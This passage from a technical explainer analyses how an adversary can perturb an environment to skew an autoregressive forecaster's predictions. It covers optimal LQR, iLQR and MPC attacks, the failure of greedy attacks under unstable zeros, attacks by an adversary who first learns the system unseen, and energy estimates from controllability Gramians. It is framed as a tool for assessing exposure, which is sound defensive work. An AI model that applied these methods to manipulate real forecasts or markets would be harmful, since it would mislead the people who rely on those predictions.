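Two easy checks can catch such errors. The first is to solve for the whole plan at once. According to the Stanford notes, without noise it is one large least-squares problem, which any standard solver can handle. A plain solver's work grows with the cube of the number of steps, while the recursion's grows linearly, but ten steps are few enough for either, and the two answers must agree. The second check needs only a pocket calculator. At the best push, a tiny extra push must increase the penalty on pushing by exactly as much as it reduces the penalty on missing the target. In the running example, the last active push is −0.780 and the forecast after it misses by 0.117. An extra push would change that forecast by 0.6 times its size, so 0.6 × 0.117 must equal 0.09 × 0.780, and both are 0.0702.

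### The steady attack

Far from the end of the attack, the rule hardly changes from one step to the next. In the running example it has settled by the fifth step from the end, at

$$u_t = -0.752 - 0.404\,x_t.$$

This quick settling is typical. The Stanford notes plot the rule for a two-number system over 20 steps, with three very different penalties on the final state, and the three sets of curves merge well before the backward recursion reaches the first step. An assessor who doesn't know when an attack will end can therefore use the steady rule, found by running the recursion until the numbers multiplying the state stop changing. $P_t$ is not a reliable test of this when the state vector contains a 1, because its top-left entry usually keeps growing as each further step adds to the total cost.

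Simple algebra confirms where the steady rule leads. To hit the target exactly, the adversary would have to hold the state at 0.167, because 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.167 = 1. The environment would move from there to 1.083 by itself, so each step would take a push of −0.917. The adversary can do slightly better by accepting a small miss. A constant push $u$ changes the forecast by $1.2u$, as before, so the cost per step is $(1.1 + 1.2u)^2 + 0.09u^2$. The minimum is at

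$$u = -\frac{1.32}{1.53} = -0.863,$$

with the state at 0.275 and the forecast at 1.065. The steady rule settles at these same values.

Ignoring noise, the total cost is 8.74 for doing nothing, 0.667 for hitting the target exactly, and 0.617 for the LQR attack. Most of the reduction in this example comes from attacking at all, and optimising the attack adds comparatively little.

Each value of $\lambda$ gives one compromise between accuracy and push energy. Repeating the calculation for many values traces a curve, and no attack has both a smaller total squared miss and less push energy than a point on that curve.

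### When the adversary wants one particular day

The steady rule suits an adversary who wants every next-step forecast to be near 1. The recursion gives a very different plan for an adversary with the "last day" pattern, who cares only about forecasts of time 10. The table shows both plans without noise, for the same start, target and $\lambda$.

| Time | "Tomorrow": state | Forecast of next step | Push | "Last day": state | Forecast of time 10 | Push |
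|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.75 | 0 | 2.24 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | −0.85 | 0.47 | 2.23 | −0.79 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.06 | −0.86 | 0.45 | 2.22 | −1.12 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.06 | −0.86 | 0.11 | 2.19 | −1.49 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1.06 | −0.86 | −0.44 | 2.12 | −1.82 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.06 | −0.86 | −1.04 | 1.99 | −1.93 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 1.06 | −0.86 | −1.45 | 1.77 | −1.63 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 1.07 | −0.85 | −1.35 | 1.47 | −0.99 |
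| 8 | 0.28 | 1.07 | −0.78 | −0.67 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.27 | 1.06 | 0 |

The second adversary drives the state well below zero in the middle of the period and then lets the environment bring it back up. A forecast made at time 6 about time 10 gives the current state a weight of only 0.13, so the state has to change a lot to move the forecast noticeably. By time 9 the weight is 0.6, and a state of −1.45 would give a forecast of 0.03, far below the target. The adversary has to plan the state's return in advance, so its pushes start shrinking at time 6.

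This attack uses 2.4 times the push energy of the first but lowers the total cost by only 32%, from 13.05 to 8.90, compared with 93% for the first. Early forecasts of a distant time depend so weakly on the present that no reasonable push changes them much. An adversary who cared only about the final forecast of time 10 could ignore the earlier ones and save most of the energy.

Both adversaries also push less near the end, and the first lets its last forecast drift to 1.12. The cost function includes nothing after time 10, so the last pushes can improve fewer forecasts. If the real adversary would continue past time 10, this reduction is an artefact of the chosen $T$. An assessor can avoid it by setting $T$ several steps beyond the period of interest.

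### What an impatient adversary gets wrong

A *greedy* adversary uses a simpler method than planning backwards and looks only one step ahead. It chooses the push that minimises its own penalty plus the squared miss of the next forecast.

In the running example, the greedy rule's cost per step is only 5% above the minimum. The greedy rule applies the rule for $u_8$ at every step, since that push had only one forecast left to improve. Under the greedy rule, the state settles at 0.37 and the forecast at 1.12.

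Chen and Zhu compared the two kinds of adversary on an environment in which the next value depends on the last three. They ran 50 trials and averaged the attack costs.

| Adversary | Mean attack cost |
|---|---|
| None | 133.9 |
| LQR | 11.5 |
| Greedy | 1,492 |

The LQR attack cut the cost by more than 90%, while the greedy attack multiplied it by eleven. By its own measure, the greedy adversary would have done far better by not attacking. The paper fairly calls this attack myopic, but myopia did little harm in the running example. The forecaster's weights show what is different here.

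This forecaster gives the latest value a weight of 0.41, the previous value −0.29 and the value before that −0.68. Raising today's value by 1 raises the next forecast by 0.41, then lowers the following one by 0.29 and the one after that by 0.68. The weights add up to −0.56, so a lasting rise in the state lowers the forecast. An adversary who wants a permanently higher forecast has to lower the state, even though this lowers the forecast at first.

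Suppose pushes carry no penalty, the recent values are all zero, the forecaster has no constant term and the target is 1. The greedy adversary picks whatever next value makes the next forecast 1. A patient adversary moves the state straight to −1.79 and holds it there, because −0.56 × −1.79 ≈ 1.

| Time | Greedy: state | Greedy: forecast | Patient: state | Patient: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
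| 1 | 2.44 | 1 | −1.79 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 4.16 | 1 | −1.79 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 9.43 | 1 | −1.79 | 1 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 1 | −1.79 | 1 |
| 5 | 29.4 | 1 | −1.79 | 1 |
| 6 | 49.8 | 1 | −1.79 | 1 |

The greedy adversary gets exactly the forecast it wants at every step, but the state diverges. Its first increase in the state lowers the next two forecasts, so it compensates with a larger increase, which lowers later forecasts even more. The patient adversary misses its target badly on two forecasts, then gets the forecast it wants for as long as it holds the state in place.

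### Unstable zeros

The speed of the runaway follows from the forecaster's weights. Suppose that the state is multiplied by the same number $z$ at every step. The forecast is then proportional to

$$0.41z^2 - 0.29z - 0.68,$$

which is zero at $z = 1.69$ and at $z = -0.98$. Control theorists call such values *zeros*. A pattern that grows by 69% a step has no effect at all on this forecaster's output, since the three weighted values cancel exactly. An adversary who looks only at the forecast has no reason to stop the pattern. Control theorists call a system *unstable* when small deviations grow over time instead of dying out, and a zero whose size is greater than 1 is an *unstable zero*. The zero at −0.98 is harmless in the long run, because its pattern flips sign and shrinks by 2% at each step.

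The actual experiment penalized pushes, which slowed the runaway growth in errors. Under such a penalty, a greedy adversary moves the state only part of the way from where the environment was heading to the value that would make the forecast perfect. With weights like these and $\lambda = 0.09$, it moves the state about 65% of the way. For the environment and penalty in the comparison, the combined rule multiplies errors by about 1.22 at each step instead of 1.69. The objective is quadratic, so it still grows by nearly half per step. Oddly, a larger penalty helps this adversary by keeping it from following its own rule so closely.

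Engineers have the same difficulty when they invert a system, that is, calculate the input that would make a machine follow a path exactly. *An Optimal Stable Selective Model Inversion for Nonminimum-phase Systems* (2019) explains that the inverse of a system with unstable zeros (a "nonminimum-phase" system) is itself unstable, so nobody can use it directly. The greedy adversary with free pushes applies exactly this inverse. In state attacks where a push changes only the newest value, the zeros come from the forecaster's weights alone. In other attacks, they can also come from the environment, and the 2019 paper notes that sampling often enough creates them in some motion systems.

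A patient adversary avoids the runaway but cannot remove the zero. Each value of the state enters three successive forecasts, with weights 0.41, −0.29 and −0.68. Dividing the forecast made at time 1 by 1.69, the one at time 2 by 1.69² and so on makes those three contributions cancel, so for any attack that starts from zero and keeps the state within bounds,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{\hat{x}_{t+1|t}}{1.69^{\,t}} = 0.$$

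The forecasts cannot all be positive, so an adversary who wants them high must accept some low ones. These set the adversary back least if they come early, when they carry the most weight in the sum. The patient attack in the table satisfies the equation exactly, with −0.73 and −0.21 balancing all the 1s that follow. Its total squared miss is 4.47. The smallest total that satisfies the equation is $(1.69 + 1)/(1.69 - 1)$, or about 3.9, and reducing the penalty on pushes cannot lower it further.

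*Fundamental limitations of monotonic tracking systems* (2025) describes the general result for continuous-time systems, where a positive zero corresponds to a zero above 1 here. A linear controller can bring such a system's output to a new level without moving it the wrong way at any point only if the system has no real zeros at or above 0. More planning or a better model doesn't help, because the system's unstable zeros remain under any controller that keeps it stable.

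The balance holds only if the state stays bounded indefinitely. An adversary who needs only two high forecasts can get them greedily, at states of 2.44 and 4.16, and stop before the debt has grown. The LQR calculation produces this plan when $T$ is small and the penalty on pushes is low, because its objective ignores everything after $T$.

Unstable zeros also restrict which targets an attack can reach. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) states that a bounded input cannot make a system with unstable zeros follow every bounded target. Without noise, the system can still follow a constant target if it has no zero at exactly 1. For a forecaster, a zero at 1 means that the weights sum to zero. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the forecast depends only on the latest change, so holding the state constant, even at an extreme value, does not shift it. To keep that forecast 0.1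 too high, the adversary would have to keep raising the state by a further 0.2 at every step.

An assessor can compute the zeros from the weights in a minute. A forecaster of order 1 has none, which is why acting greedily did so little harm in the running example. A higher-order forecaster has no unstable zeros if the absolute value of the weight on the latest value is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other weights. Otherwise it may have one. For example, the forecaster with weights 0.5 and −0.6, from the 2016 paper by Alfeld and colleagues, has an unstable zero at 1.2.

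This check matters most to someone who estimates exposure by simulating attacks, because they would naturally program the greedy attack first. Against the third-order forecaster, that attack would have made attacks appear to backfire, even though a planned attack reduced the cost from 133.9 to 11.5.

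## When the environment is nonlinear or unknown

In a linear environment, a push of 2 has twice the effect of a push of 1, and recent history doesn't change that effect. As Potter (1999) notes in *Nonlinear Time Series Modelling*, a linear model of economic growth predicts the same response to a one-point shock whether growth in the last period was 8% or −8%. In a nonlinear environment, the effect of a push may not be proportional to its size and may depend on recent history, so the LQR recursion no longer gives the exact answer.

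One of the test environments in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* shows how different things can get:

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{2x_t}{1+0.8x_t^2} + u_t + w_t, \qquad \sigma = 0.1.$$

Without pushes or noise, the state settles at 1.118 if it starts above zero and at −1.118 if it starts below. Near either level the curve is flat, so a small deviation disappears almost completely in one step. A small deviation from zero doubles at each step. An adversary therefore has to keep pushing to hold the state slightly away from 1.118, but can stop once the state is below zero, because it will then settle at −1.118 without further pushes.

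### Planning, acting and planning again

For nonlinear environments, Chen and Zhu's attack nests one standard method inside another. The outer method is *model predictive control* (MPC). At each time step, the adversary observes the state, plans its pushes over a look-ahead of $l$ steps, and carries out only the first push.

Each plan replaces every future noise term $w_t$ with its average, zero. This doesn't make the plan worse in a linear environment, because additive noise doesn't change the best rule for pushing, but it is an approximation in a nonlinear one.

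That leaves a nonlinear problem without noise, and the inner method, *iterative LQR* (iLQR), looks for a solution as follows:

1. Guess a sequence of pushes. With no better idea, guess zero for all of them.
2. Run the environment's equation with these pushes and record the states. This is the trial trajectory.
3. At each step of the trajectory, replace the curved dynamics with their tangent. If $\delta x_t$ and $\delta u_t$ are small changes to the trial state and push, then $\delta x_{t+1} \approx f_x\,\delta x_t + f_u\,\delta u_t$, where $f_x$ and $f_u$ are the slopes of $f$ at that point.
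4. The dynamics of the changes are now linear and the costs still quadratic, so the LQR recursion gives the best changes exactly.
5. Add the changes to the trial pushes and return to step 2. Stop when the changes are negligible.

In a linear environment, the tangent matches the environment exactly, so the first round gives the exact answer. In a nonlinear environment, each round solves a slightly inaccurate version of the problem, and the hope is that the errors shrink as the changes get smaller.

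### A cheaper attack that the method misses

Suppose the state is at 1.118 and the forecaster simply predicts that the latest value will repeat. The adversary wants nine next-step forecasts of −1.118, with $\lambda = 10$. To keep the arithmetic short, let it push only once, at the start. Ignoring noise, the attack cost depends on the push like this:

| Push | State just after | State by the ninth forecast | Attack cost |
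|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 45.0 |
| −0.28 | 0.84 | 1.12 | 44.4 |
| −0.80 | 0.32 | 1.12 | 45.4 |
| −1.00 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 44.0 |
| −1.19 | −0.07 | −1.12 | 17.3 |
| −1.40 | −0.28 | −1.12 | 20.7 |

Starting from a guess of zero, iLQR moves to −0.20, −0.25 and −0.27, then settles at about −0.28, because any slightly larger or smaller push has a higher cost. This push lowers the cost by 0.6 out of 45, while the best push, −1.19, lowers it by 27.7. To reach the best push, the method would have to pass through pushes with a higher cost than the one it has found, and the tangents along its trajectory don't show that the cost falls steeply beyond zero.

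An assessor who ran only this calculation would conclude that the forecaster was almost immune to attack. An attack found by iLQR shows that the adversary can do at least that well, but an attack that takes much less effort may still exist.

The usual precaution is to start from several guesses. Li and Todorov introduced the method in 2004 in *Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator Design for Nonlinear Biological Movement Systems*. They tried 100 random starts on a simulated arm with six muscle groups, and about half reached the best solution they knew of. At that rate, five random starts would all fail about 3% of the time, but nobody knows the rate for a new environment in advance.

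iLQR can also move from a good initial guess to a worse one. Starting from a push of −1.5, with a cost of 23.2, its first correction is +0.97. The new push of −0.53 is on the wrong side of the divide and has a cost of 44.8. Tassa, Erez and Todorov (2012), in *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization*, warn that a full correction can carry the trajectory outside the region where the tangents are accurate. They shrink the correction until the cost falls by a reasonable fraction of the predicted amount. Here, a quarter of the correction gives a push of −1.26 and a cost of 17.9. Chen and Zhu's published algorithm always takes the full correction, so anyone who reuses it should add this check.

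*Complexity Bounds of Iterative Linear Quadratic Optimization Algorithms* (Roulet, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2022) proves that a version of iLQR that penalizes large corrections finds the global optimum if the costs curve upward in every direction of the state, the pushes at each step can move the state in any direction, and the pushes themselves are not penalized. State attacks rarely meet the second condition, because a push changes only the newest value when the state holds several past values. They don't meet the third, because an attack cost always penalizes pushes.

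### Noise and the look-ahead

In the table, the push with the lowest objective value, 17.3, leaves the state at −0.07, less than one standard deviation of noise from the dividing line. About a quarter of the time, noise would carry the state back across and the push would fail. A push of −1.4 has a higher value, 20.7, but almost never fails, so it does better on average. Planning with the noise set to zero ignores this risk.

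Replanning at every step corrects much of the error. If the adversary finds the state at 0.03 instead of −0.07 after its first push, a small second push completes the crossing. This works here because a small push is enough to correct the mistake, and it would not help an adversary that can push only once.

The look-ahead determines whether crossing seems worthwhile. Over the next three forecasts, the objective that the adversary minimizes is above 16 for crossing and 14.4 for the small push of −0.28, so an adversary with a look-ahead of three would not cross, however many starting guesses it tried. Over four forecasts, crossing is better, at 17.2 against 19.4 for the small push. With a look-ahead of one, MPC differs from the greedy attack only in how it treats noise.

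A longer look-ahead can do worse because it relies on the model further into the future. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) varied the look-ahead from 10 to 100 steps in linear systems whose dynamics change over time, and measured the extra cost compared with the best plan in hindsight. The shortest look-ahead did worst, but with the largest prediction errors, a look-ahead of 20 did best, and the extra cost fluctuated and rose from 30 onward. For nonlinear systems, *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (2022) proves that MPC stays close to the best trajectory if the look-ahead is long enough and the prediction errors are small enough. An assessor who knows the environment's equation can increase the look-ahead until the attack cost stops falling, but it makes sense for an adversary with a rough model to try shorter ones too.

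Reusing earlier plans makes computing time less of an obstacle. Tassa and colleagues start each new plan from the previous one, shifted by a step, and often need only one correction. But a poor plan tends to carry over into the next, so an assessor should still plan from scratch occasionally.

### An attack on a forecast of US output

Chen and Zhu tried MPC with iLQR on a model of quarterly growth in US real gross national product (GNP), which Tiao and Tsay had fitted to data from 1947 to 1991. It is a threshold model that switches between four linear rules, or regimes, according to recent values. Kapetanios describes these regimes as worsening and improving contractions and expansions in *Threshold Models for Trended Time Series*.

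| Regime | Last quarter's growth | This quarter's growth | Next quarter's growth, before noise | Noise ($\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening contraction | Zero or negative | Same or lower | $-0.015 - 1.076x_t$ | 0.0062 |
| Improving contraction | Zero or negative | Higher | $-0.006 + 0.630x_t - 0.756x_{t-1}$ | 0.0132 |
| Worsening expansion | Positive | Same or lower | $0.006 + 0.438x_t$ | 0.0094 |
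| Improving expansion | Positive | Higher | $0.004 + 0.443x_t$ | 0.0082 |

Which direction to push depends on the regime. Extra growth this quarter raises next quarter's growth in an expansion but lowers it in a worsening contraction, unless the extra growth is enough to end that regime.

The forecaster ignores the regimes and predicts $0.0041 + 0.33x_t + 0.13x_{t-1}$. The adversary has the "last day" pattern. It wants every forecast of growth in quarter 10 to be 0.01, or 1%, and plans five steps ahead with $\tilde\lambda = 0.001$. Over 50 simulated trials, the mean costs were:

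| Adversary | Mean attack cost (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.87 |
| MPC with iLQR | 3.03 |
| Greedy | 3.23 |

MPC cut the cost by 56%, and the greedy attack cut it by 53%. In the third-order environment of the previous section, by contrast, the greedy attack multiplied the cost by eleven.

The weights explain much of the difference. Both of this forecaster's weights are positive, and its only zero is at −0.39, so raising growth now never lowers a later forecast. The greedy adversary also seldom has to undo its earlier pushes. As quarter 10 approaches, forecasts for that quarter become more sensitive to current growth, and the growth needed to reach the target falls by about 44% a quarter. In an expansion, excess growth shrinks faster, by about 56% a quarter without further pushes, so the earlier pushes tend to leave growth too low and seldom too high.

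Looking ahead helps only by spreading the effort better over time. The MPC adversary made larger perturbations than the greedy adversary in the early quarters and could then make smaller ones. In the trial that Chen and Zhu plot, MPC's perturbation at time 4 was 0.059 and produced a forecast of 0.0084, while the greedy adversary's was 0.072 and produced a forecast of only 0.0079.

The experiment is a weaker test of nonlinear planning than the four regimes suggest. Pushes of this size probably kept the simulated economy in expansion nearly all the time, and the two expansion rules are almost identical. An adversary using plain LQR with either rule might have done about as well.

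A harder test would start in a contraction, where the jumps between regimes matter. Suppose growth this quarter is slightly positive. If last quarter's growth was just below zero, the rule for the next quarter has a constant of −0.006, and if it was just above zero, the constant is 0.004. A tiny push can therefore change later growth by about a percentage point, but the slopes that iLQR uses do not reflect this jump. *iLQR for Piecewise-Smooth Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2021) uses a saltation matrix to correct the slopes at each switch in systems that move continuously between switches. A quarterly model has no moment of crossing at which to apply this correction. An assessor can start iLQR from trajectories that pass through different regimes, or fit one of the smooth-transition models that Potter describes, which replace each jump with a steep but continuous curve.

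The published figures are also inconsistent. With the printed constant of 0.0041 and no attack, the forecasts would settle near 0.0076 and the cost would be about 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 6.87 × 10⁻⁴. A constant of 0.00041 gives about 6.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the decimal point was probably misplaced. Anyone who reproduces the experiment with the printed constant will find that the adversary has much less to gain.

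Even with the smaller constant, the pushes are very large. The push of 0.059 adds 5.9 percentage points to growth in one quarter, which is four to ten times the standard deviation of the noise, but it moves a forecast by less than one percentage point.

### An adversary who knows neither equation

So far the adversary has known both the environment's dynamics and the forecaster. One that knows neither can estimate them from data, which engineers call *system identification*. Chen and Zhu's version needs to see the states and the published forecasts, and to know that a push adds directly to the next value. It works like this:

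1. Watch without pushing until there are enough data.
2. Fit a linear model of the environment to the most recent $b$ steps, by regressing each new value, minus the push that went into it, on the $p$ values before it.
3. Fit a linear model of the forecaster to the same steps, by regressing its forecasts on the values it had seen.
4. Plan with LQR as if both models were correct, and carry out the first push.
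5. Observe the result, drop the oldest step from the data, and return to step 2.

An attacker can usually work out a linear forecaster's weights from a few of its published forecasts. Learning the environment is harder because noise obscures every step.

The test ran the environment with two resting levels for 50 steps, starting at 3. The forecaster had order 1, and the adversary's target for every next-step forecast was 2. The adversary fitted models of order 3 to a buffer of 15 steps, so it watched for 17 steps before its first push. For comparison, a fully informed adversary used MPC with iLQR and began at the same time. Over 100 trials, the mean cost was 4.20 for the uninformed adversary and 1.43 for the informed one. In the trial that Chen and Zhu plot, the states and forecasts swung erratically between about steps 20 and 25 before the forecasts reached the target.

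The quiet period before the attack helps to explain the swings. By about the fourth step, the state has settled near 1.118 and moves only with the noise. From fifteen such observations, the adversary can estimate the environment's slope only to within about 0.3 either way, and only near that level. An order-1 forecaster fitted to a series like this one probably learns a negative weight, about −0.2, because the initial drop from 3 to about 0.73 dominates the fit. To raise its forecast from 1.1 to 2, the adversary must therefore drive the state down to about −3. On the way, the environment's slope rises from 0 to 2 and then becomes negative again. The adversary bases its first pushes on a model fitted near 1.118, and it gets data about the new region only from the response to those pushes.

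Observing for longer would therefore have helped little, because it would have improved the estimate of the slope near 1.118, which is of little use at −3. A careful adversary would do better to move in small steps and refit along the way, which would make the attack slower but less conspicuous.

Research on industrial control systems has examined a similar trade-off. In *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), an attacker first learns how a plant behaves, then takes over its controls while sending the operator fake sensor readings. A later paper, *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), bounds the chance of detection in terms of the time spent learning. If the attacker's estimate is poor, the fake readings don't fit the plant's true behaviour. In a state attack the readings are genuine, so a poor estimate shows up instead as erratic movement of the environment.

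The main result for an assessor is that secrecy did not prevent the attack, though it roughly tripled the adversary's total cost and made the attack leave visible traces for a few steps. The factor of three is only a rough guide. The informed adversary planned ten steps ahead and the uninformed one only five, so part of the gap may come from the shorter look-ahead. The comparison also seems to leave out the waiting period. During the 17 steps the uninformed adversary spends watching, the forecasts stay near 1.1, and their squared misses add up to about 13, far more than either reported total. An informed adversary would have no reason to wait. The delay alone would have protected this forecaster if the target were short-lived, such as a contract that settles in ten steps.

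### What a limit on pushes would change

In all these experiments, even in the GNP case, the environment is a single series simulated from an equation. None of the environments has many interacting parts, as the traffic around a driverless car does. There is also no hard limit on the adversary's push, only a quadratic penalty. For example, holding the two-level environment near −3 takes a push of roughly −2.3 at every step, or 23 times the standard deviation of the noise.

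A hard limit on the size of each push can matter far more in a nonlinear environment than in a linear one. In the running example, halving the largest allowed push halves the largest lasting change in the forecast. In the two-level environment, the pull back toward 1.118 is strongest at a state of about 0.54, where it is 0.336 per step. Without noise, an adversary limited to pushes of 0.35 can move the state past zero in 21 steps, after which the state settles at −1.118 on its own. With a limit of 0.30, the adversary can't move the state below about 0.71, and the state returns to 1.118 once the pushes stop.

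## Estimating whether an attack is cheap or expensive

The LQR recursion gives the cost of a particular attack, but it doesn't show why that cost is low or how it would change in a slightly different environment. A few short formulas show both, using only the environment's dynamics, the forecaster's weights and a list of the places where the adversary can push. Numbers given without a source are new calculations that omit noise.

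### Reaching a state for one forecast

An environment is *controllable* if pushes can bring its state to any value in a finite time. A single series, such as a price, is always controllable, because each push changes the newest value, so after $p$ pushes the adversary has chosen all of the last $p$ values. But controllability doesn't measure how much effort the pushes take. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, point out that steering many controllable networks to certain states would take too much energy to be possible in practice.

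To see where the energy goes, let $x_t$ stand for the deviation of a one-number environment from its resting value, with $x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t$. The number $a$ measures persistence and is 0.5 in the running example. An adversary wants a deviation of $v$ after $T$ steps. A push at the last moment counts in full, and a push made $k$ steps earlier has shrunk to $a^k$ of its size. The cheapest plan makes each push proportional to the share of it that survives, and its push energy is

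$$\frac{v^2}{W}, \qquad W = 1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(T-1)}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and ten steps, $W$ is 1.33, so raising the state by 1 takes an energy of at least 0.75. To do it with that energy, the last push is 0.75, the one before it is 0.375, and each earlier push is half the size of the one after it. A single push of 1 at the last step would take an energy of 1.

When the state consists of several numbers, $W$ becomes a matrix, the *controllability Gramian*:

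$$W = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k.$$

The least push energy needed to shift the state by $v$ is then $v^\top W^{-1} v$, where $v$ is the difference between the state the adversary wants and the state the environment would reach without a push. To compute this from the stacked vector $\mathbf{x}_t$, one must first remove the 1 at the top, because no push can change it and leaving it in makes $W$ non-invertible.

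*Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) emphasises that the energy depends heavily on the direction of the shift. In an environment with $a = 0.95$, an adversary with plenty of time needs an energy of 0.1 to raise the last two values by 1 each. Raising the latest value by 1 and lowering the one before it by 1 takes 3.9, because the adversary has to reverse the environment within a single step.

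An adversary doesn't care about the state for its own sake, and any state that produces the right forecast will do. If the forecast responds to the state with weights $c$, the least energy for shifting it by $D$ is

$$\frac{D^2}{c^\top W c}.$$

In the environment just described, moving a forecaster that uses half the difference between the last two values therefore takes 39 times as much effort as moving one that averages them.

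### Reading the Gramian from ordinary data

An assessor can sometimes estimate the Gramian $W$ without modelling the environment. Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems*, note that if unit-variance noise enters a network at the same points as the pushes, the covariance matrix of the states equals the Gramian. In Chen and Zhu's set-up the noise does enter there, with variance $\sigma^2$. Without an attack, the environment's fluctuations therefore have covariance $\sigma^2 W$, and shifting the environment by $k$ of its usual standard deviations takes a push energy of $k^2\sigma^2$, given enough time.

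The running example confirms this. The state's standard deviation is 0.115, so a shift of 0.5 is 4.33 standard deviations, and $4.33^2 \times 0.01$ is 0.1875. The Gramian calculation, $0.75 \times 0.5^2$, gives the same answer. If small disturbances move an environment far from its resting value, an adversary can also move it with small pushes.

The shortcut fails if the fluctuations come from a source the adversary can't influence. Electricity demand may swing widely with the weather, but the owner of a paper mill can't change the weather. Sensor errors also inflate the variance and make the environment look easier to push than it is.

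### Holding a forecast in place

Reaching a state is enough if the victim acts on one forecast. If the victim acts every day, the adversary has to stay there. A deviation of $s$ would lose $(1-a)s$ in the next step, so the adversary must put that much back each time. Moving a next-step forecast by $D$ takes a deviation of $D/c$, where $c$ is now the forecaster's single weight, and the push energy per step is

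$$\left(\frac{(1-a)\,D}{c}\right)^2.$$

With $a = 0.5$, $c = 0.6$ and $D = 0.3$, this is 0.0625, the square of the push of 0.25 from the earlier sections. The table compares the energy needed to reach a deviation of 1 in the state with the energy needed to hold it.

| Persistence $a$ | Reaching it in 10 steps | Reaching it in 100 steps | Holding it, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
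| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.098 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.04 | about a billionth | 0.01 |

Reaching a given state is equally easy in the first two environments, but holding it takes nine times as much effort in the first, where a deviation changes sign at every step. At $a = 1$ the environment stays wherever the adversary leaves it. At $a = 1.1$ a deviation grows by itself, which provides most of the movement to a distant state, but the adversary then has to push in the opposite direction to hold the environment there.

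Extra time barely helps an adversary at $a = 0.5$, because early pushes have faded by the deadline. At $a = 1$ the energy needed falls in proportion to $1/T$, and in an unstable environment it falls exponentially. Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, derive the same three patterns for networks in continuous time, but with the stable and unstable cases swapped, because they calculate the energy needed to bring a displaced network back to rest. Together, the two calculations show how hard an attack is to undo. An operator can wait for a deviation to fade at $a = 0.5$, but at $a = 1.1$ an operator with ten steps needs an energy of 0.25 to cancel a deviation that the adversary created with 0.04.

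For a forecaster and an environment that use several past values, add up the weights. Let $G$ be the change in the forecast that a constant push of 1 eventually produces:

$$G = \frac{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_p}{1 - (\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_p)},$$

where the $\alpha$s are the environment's own weights. Holding the forecast off by $D$ then takes $(D/G)^2$ per step. In the running example $G$ is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. In the third-order environment where the greedy attack failed, the forecaster's weights add up to −0.56 and the environment's to −0.6, so $G$ is −0.35 and the same shift takes about twelve times the energy.

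### The price of distance

For a forecast $h$ steps ahead, $c^h$ replaces $c$. With $c = 0.6$, a two-step forecast takes 2.8 times as much energy to shift as a next-step forecast, and a five-step forecast takes $1/0.6^8$, or about 60 times as much. To raise the running example's five-step forecast by 0.3, the adversary would have to hold the state near 5.9 instead of 2, with a push of 1.93 at every step.

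This protection disappears when the forecaster predicts that deviations will last. A forecaster that fits its environment well has a $c$ close to $a$, so persistence both makes the state easy for the adversary to hold and carries the state's effect into distant forecasts. The table gives the energy per step needed to hold a forecast off by 1 when $c = a$.

| $a = c$ | Next-step forecast | Five-step forecast |
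|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 256 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| 0.95 | 0.0028 | 0.0042 |

At five steps, the least persistent of these environments takes about 60,000 times as much effort to exploit as the most persistent. Making the forecaster more accurate can't remove this exposure, because accuracy brings $c$ close to $a$.

### Why the three target patterns differ so much

*State Attack on Autoregressive Models* (2019), another version of Chen and Zhu's paper, reports simulated costs for the running example under all three target patterns. The environment starts at 0, and the adversary wants forecasts of 1.

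| Pattern | Cost without an attack | Cost of the best attack | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tomorrow" | 7.99 | 0.64 | 8% |
| "Last day" | 12.82 | 8.95 | 70% |
| "All predictions" | 55.89 | 34.50 | 62% |

These figures include random noise from the simulation. The costs of the first two attacks are close to the noise-free values calculated earlier, 0.62 and 8.90. Without noise, the third attack would have a cost of 33.85, compared with 57.57 for doing nothing, so little of the difference between the patterns is due to chance.

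The "tomorrow" result follows from $G$. An adversary that applies the best constant push reduces the cost to $\lambda/(\lambda + G^2)$ of its original value. With $\lambda = 0.09$ and $G = 1.2$, that is 6%. Over ten steps the adversary does slightly worse, because it has to get started and it stops pushing near the end.

For the "last day" pattern, distance matters most. The next table shows the state that would put a forecast exactly on target, the penalty $\lambda$ times the energy needed to reach that state from the resting value of 2, and the squared miss that reaching it would remove.

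| Steps ahead | State needed | Penalty | Squared miss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.21 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| 3 | −3.5 | 2.07 | 1.43 |
| 5 | −13.8 | 16.9 | 1.51 |
| 9 | −122 | 1,034 | 1.56 |

Correcting a forecast completely is worthwhile one or two steps ahead, but not three or more. The adversary can still partly correct more distant misses, and one large excursion of the state improves several forecasts at once. But three-quarters of the cost that remains after the best attack comes from the first five forecasts, which the attack hardly affects.

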